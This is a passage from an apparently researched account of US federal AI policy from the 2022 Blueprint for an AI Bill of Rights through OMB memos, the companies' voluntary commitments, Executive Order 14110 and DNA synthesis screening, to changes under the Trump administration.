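The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected for other reasons. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), it complained that OSTP had formally asked for comments only on biometrics, that the term "automated system" was far too broad, and that outside audits made little sense before there was agreement on how to audit AI. The Chamber and its AI working group both appear on the list of private meetings, so the Chamber could hardly say that OSTP had ignored it. But the public cannot tell who asked for what in private meetings, and OSTP never put a draft out for comment.

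The Chamber preferred voluntary frameworks like the one that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was then writing. Congress had ordered that work in the same 2020 law that set up the National AI Initiative Office. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after workshops and several public drafts. The framework helps organisations to "map, measure, manage, and govern" the risks of their AI systems.

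A week before NIST released its AI framework, two Republican House committee chairs, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to Prabhakar that the Blueprint was sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy". FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* compares NIST's definition of an AI system with OSTP's definition of an automated system. NIST's definition covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, while OSTP's includes much simpler software. Lucas and Comer also thought NIST's process had been "much more rigorous, transparent, and open".

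At the launch of NIST's framework, Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*, called it and the Blueprint "complementary frameworks". She said that each office had helped with the other's text and that the Blueprint dealt with "one critical category of risks", those to people's rights. FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* reports that Prabhakar later gave Lucas and Comer a similar answer. She wrote that the Blueprint could not contradict NIST's definition of AI because it did not adopt one.

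That reply is correct, and a company could follow both documents at once. Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the inconsistencies were real but probably not very important as long as neither document was binding.

The more important difference is the purpose of the two documents. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, while OSTP started from what the people affected are owed. The retail chain could follow NIST's framework, record that its software sometimes rejects good applicants, and accept that. Under the Blueprint, it would still owe each of those applicants an explanation and a person to appeal to.

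### What the focus on rights left out

Nelson also conceded that there were other risks by referring to "one critical category of risks." The Blueprint came out eight weeks before ChatGPT and contains very little about general-purpose models like the one behind it. Engler noted that OSTP had not intended the Blueprint as universal guidance for AI, and had given little space to critical infrastructure, most consumer products and online information.

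Some of the principles extend further. OSTP wanted developers to consider deliberate misuse and not to release systems that could foreseeably endanger a community. But it asked them to test a system for its intended use and setting. A general-purpose model has no single use or setting, and its most serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, can arise without any automated decision about a particular person. The Blueprint does not ask developers to test for such abilities, warn the government about what they find, or protect a model from theft. It relies on a person being able to overrule the system when it makes an error, which would help little if people had lost the ability to control it.

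The Blueprint's focus on existing harms was defensible in October 2022. Identifiable people had already been wrongfully arrested or had lost benefits, and OSTP could point to remedies that worked. But it left the White House without a comparable document on the most capable models when they became a political issue a few months later.

### From the Blueprint to binding rules

The Blueprint's clearest effect was on the government's own use of AI. In a 2023 executive order, Biden told OMB to write rules for federal agencies. When OMB published a draft, the Leadership Conference (2023), a coalition of civil-rights groups, described it as continuing work that included the Blueprint. OMB issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. It set minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or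 safety.

Most of the five principles reappear in the memo as duties. Agencies had to test a system in realistic conditions, monitor it, look for discrimination and reduce it, consult affected groups, tell people when the system contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review. They also had to let people opt out where practicable. According to Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance*, the memo presumed that many uses of AI in employment affected rights. A federal agency with software like the retail chain's would therefore have had to do most of what the Blueprint recommended. The memo did not apply to private companies such as the chain itself.

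Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. Unlike the Blueprint, the memo also applied to much of federal law enforcement. The ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step", because national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked.

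In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2026), Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Blueprint at OSTP, and the law professor Andrew Selbst conclude that the Blueprint "fed directly into" the Biden memo. Friedler has an interest in that conclusion, but the overlap in content supports it. They also trace the Blueprint's ideas to a decade of earlier advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

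In April 2025, four months after the deadline, the Trump administration replaced the memo. The new one has a single category of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, privacy, housing, credit or employment, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI*. Agencies must still test these systems before use and assess their effects on privacy and civil rights. They also keep their chief AI officers, governance boards and public lists of AI uses, according to Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*. The new memo drops the separate duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. The administration had revoked Biden's executive order on its first day, but it kept many of the rules that came out of the order.

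The Blueprint has had less effect in the states. Its clearest effect there was on a 2023 Connecticut law, which set up a working group to assess the Blueprint and recommend whether the state should adopt an AI bill of rights based on it. California's legislature endorsed the five principles the same year, but in a nonbinding resolution. Other state laws on AI and discrimination have similar requirements, such as notice and impact assessments, but these ideas were circulating before 2022, so legislators may not have taken them from OSTP.

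### Nelson after the White House

Nelson left OSTP in February 2023 and returned to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where she is a professor. That autumn she joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel on the technology and regular talks between governments. In a January 2024 Foreign Affairs article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, she urged policymakers to consider what the public could gain from AI as well as its dangers.

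In October 2026 Nelson gave a talk on who gets to build the future, a question she and Lander had touched on in WIRED five years earlier.

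## Arati Prabhakar and the response to generative AI

Arati Prabhakar took over OSTP on 3 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She is an applied physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, and she had led two federal agencies, NIST under Clinton and DARPA under Obama. She had also spent 15 years in Silicon Valley, mostly as a venture capitalist.

The Senate confirmed her on 22 September by 56 votes to 40. *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director* (Thomas, 2022) reported that ten Republicans voted for her and that Joe Manchin was the only Democrat to vote against her. The Republicans' objections were unrelated to AI. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the committee that examined her nomination, was unhappy with her answers on "right to life issues", apparently meaning abortion and fetal tissue research. He also mentioned her "business ties" with Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic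 venture had supported a nonprofit she founded in 2018.

AI was not expected to take up much of Prabhakar's time. Congress had just passed large programmes for semiconductors, her specialty, and clean energy. Thomas listed the work ahead of her, from cancer research to free access to scientific papers, but did not mention AI.

### ChatGPT in the Oval Office

ChatGPT changed Prabhakar's job as director. She was already teaching senior officials about AI when she took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Biden what the chatbot could do. She described the meeting in a 2024 WIRED interview with Steven Levy.

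Biden had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who is from New Jersey, and had joked about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware. Prabhakar's team asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, write a Supreme Court brief on it, and then turn it into a song in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the president's desk. By Prabhakar's account, Biden said, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She then explained that such models are computer systems that people train on data and use to make "startlingly good statistical predictions".

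Biden already knew about AI, and Prabhakar thought the main change in that period was in his "sense of urgency". She did not tell Levy that the demonstration had led Biden to any particular policy.

### Prabhakar's views on AI

In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2023, Prabhakar sorted the risks of AI into four groups: false information and fraud, safety and security, civil rights and privacy, and jobs and the economy. Many of her examples had already happened, such as AI making medical diagnoses less accurate for Black people and raising mortgage rates for Hispanic people.

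By June 2024, Prabhakar thought that fake nude images, especially of women and girls, were the first harm generative AI had caused on a massive scale, as she told Hendrix (2024) in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. OSTP and the White House Gender Policy Council had asked companies to act immediately rather than wait for a law. Some payment processors, for example, already had terms that barred them from handling sales of such images but were not enforcing those terms.

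The extreme risks Prabhakar discussed involved people misusing AI. She told Congress that better models could reduce the knowledge and skill needed to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or create new biological threats. None of her four groups included the possibility of people losing control of AI, although Levy wrote that some people's fear of human extinction was one reason someone had to brief Biden.

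Prabhakar acknowledged how little anyone understands about how AI models work. They are "black box in nature", she told the Associated Press in August 2023, in an interview that Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be*. But she thought they could still be governed. She compared them to a medicine she took every day. She could not predict exactly how it would interact with her cells, but relied on clinical trials to show that it was safe enough.

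Prabhakar told Hendrix that a model, like a drug, must be safe enough "for the specific way that it will be used", so a model that is fine for poetry may be unfit to give medical advice. This standard, like the Blueprint, gives developers little help in deciding whether to release a general-purpose model at all. She called red-teaming, in which people test models by trying to make them misbehave, only a start, and wanted much more research on how to assess models.

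Prabhakar did not expect companies to solve the problem on their own. She told the Associated Press that the market was "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go". In her view, the executive branch and Congress also had to do their part.

Prabhakar also thought the market would neglect some of AI's benefits. In June 2024 OSTP held a conference on using AI for "public missions", such as better weather forecasts, new medicines and a more reliable electricity grid. She told Hendrix that many of these need models trained on specialised data from weather sensors or clinics, and not just a better chatbot. They also need public money, and Congress had just cut federal research spending. She blamed the Republicans' budget caps and pointed out that China had announced a 10% increase in the same week.

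### The voluntary commitments

The White House turned to the companies first, because it could get promises from them faster than Congress could pass a law. Seven companies signed a set of commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

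- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound or an image;
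- publish what their models can and cannot do, and what they are suitable for;
- do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people to understand and benefit from it.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it exempted GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than each signatory's own best existing model. Neither version included penalties, and the White House did not set up a system to monitor the companies.

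Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to fill that gap. They broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

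The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of danger in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

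Watermarking seems to have gone best, with an average score of 92%, though half the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other half averaged 84%, which is still high.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

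The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first companies to sign were already working in ways that fit the commitments. The study's firmest result is that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, well over a year after most of them signed. Prabhakar had called the commitments a bridge to regulation, but Congress passed no law to replace them during Biden's term.

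### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ran to about 20,000 words and gave tasks to agencies across the government. It covered safety, privacy, discrimination, competition, jobs and the government's own use of AI, for which OMB was to write the rules. Prabhakar told Levy that the order was so broad because the risks would affect different people at different times.

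Its most direct demand on AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections for the model weights, and their safety test results.

OSTP's own tasks were smaller. It was to work with OMB to identify where agencies most needed AI experts, as part of a hiring drive that Prabhakar called "a project without end". The president's council of outside science advisers, which she co-chaired, was to report on how AI could help research. OSTP also had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which became its most concrete contribution.

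### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that make any sequence a customer specifies. AI could help someone find or design the sequence of a dangerous virus, but that person would still need the physical DNA. A supplier that checks its orders can refuse to make it, whether or not AI helped design it.

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published on 29 April 2024, set out how suppliers should screen customers and orders. They were to check every customer's identity and compare each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they found a match, they had to verify that the customer had a legitimate use for the sequence, unless it posed no known risk. The framework also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

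OSTP had no power to impose this on suppliers, so the obligation fell on their customers. To receive federal life sciences funding, researchers had to buy only from companies that followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. This gave suppliers who wanted their business a reason to comply. Enforcement was the weak point, because suppliers certified their own compliance in a signed statement that they renewed every year.

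In September 2024 OSTP gave researchers until April 2025 to comply with the framework. By then Trump had revoked the executive order behind it, but the framework survived. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that it was still on the government's website in May 2025, and that documents from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy referred to it as a condition of funding.

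On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It gave the director of OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, researchers and suppliers had only rules that the government had already decided to change.

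The new policy still works through federal grants but is much stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main changes. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers, so the government no longer has to rely on their assurances. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

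The biggest gap, which OSTP left in 2024, is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science, describes other concerns raised by biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover the benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for its new work.

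Closing the largest gap would take a law, and there are bills in both chambers of Congress. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum behind screening partly to support from both parties and from industry, which wants screening to be required by law. That support may also explain why a policy that came out of Biden's AI order became stronger under Trump, even though Trump revoked the order.

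### Who led AI policy under Biden

Prabhakar explained the technology to Biden and, in Levy's words, "helped to push out" the executive order, but others had more control over the policy as a whole.

The order itself is good evidence of this. It created a White House AI Council of Cabinet secretaries and other senior officials to coordinate the work, and made Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, its chair. Prabhakar sat on the council and enjoyed its meetings, which she told Levy were more open than most at that level. Reed's position suited the job better than hers because a deputy chief of staff speaks for the president's own office when an agency misses a deadline.

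Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, helped write the order. Outsiders cannot easily separate his part in the drafting from that of Prabhakar and her staff. But AI was his whole job, while E&E News' *Her job* describes how she also had to deal with cancer, clean energy and climate research. Prabhakar never filled the post of chief technology officer. She told Levy that people in the technology industry almost always had financial ties that made them hard to recruit.

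The Commerce Department did most of the practical work on the most advanced models. It was to receive the companies' reports, and its agency NIST set up an AI Safety Institute to develop tests. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let it examine their models directly, while OSTP had no comparable access.

Prabhakar influenced the response mainly as an adviser. Reed ran the process, and Commerce had the powers that applied to AI companies. Prabhakar did not claim a larger role. She told Hendrix that in 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris set the direction and her office worked with the agencies.

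### AI policy under Trump

Prabhakar left the government when Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the executive order the same day, which ended the duty to report to Commerce. He did not cancel the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues note, but they had little force because no one was checking whether companies kept them.

Three days later Trump ordered a new AI plan. OSTP, under Michael Kratsios, led the work with the national security adviser and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. It also recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers. OSTP had a more central role in this plan than in Biden's order.

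In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to coordinate AI policy from outside OSTP as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. His appointment followed warnings from technology leaders that AI could go rogue, which Trump had largely dismissed.
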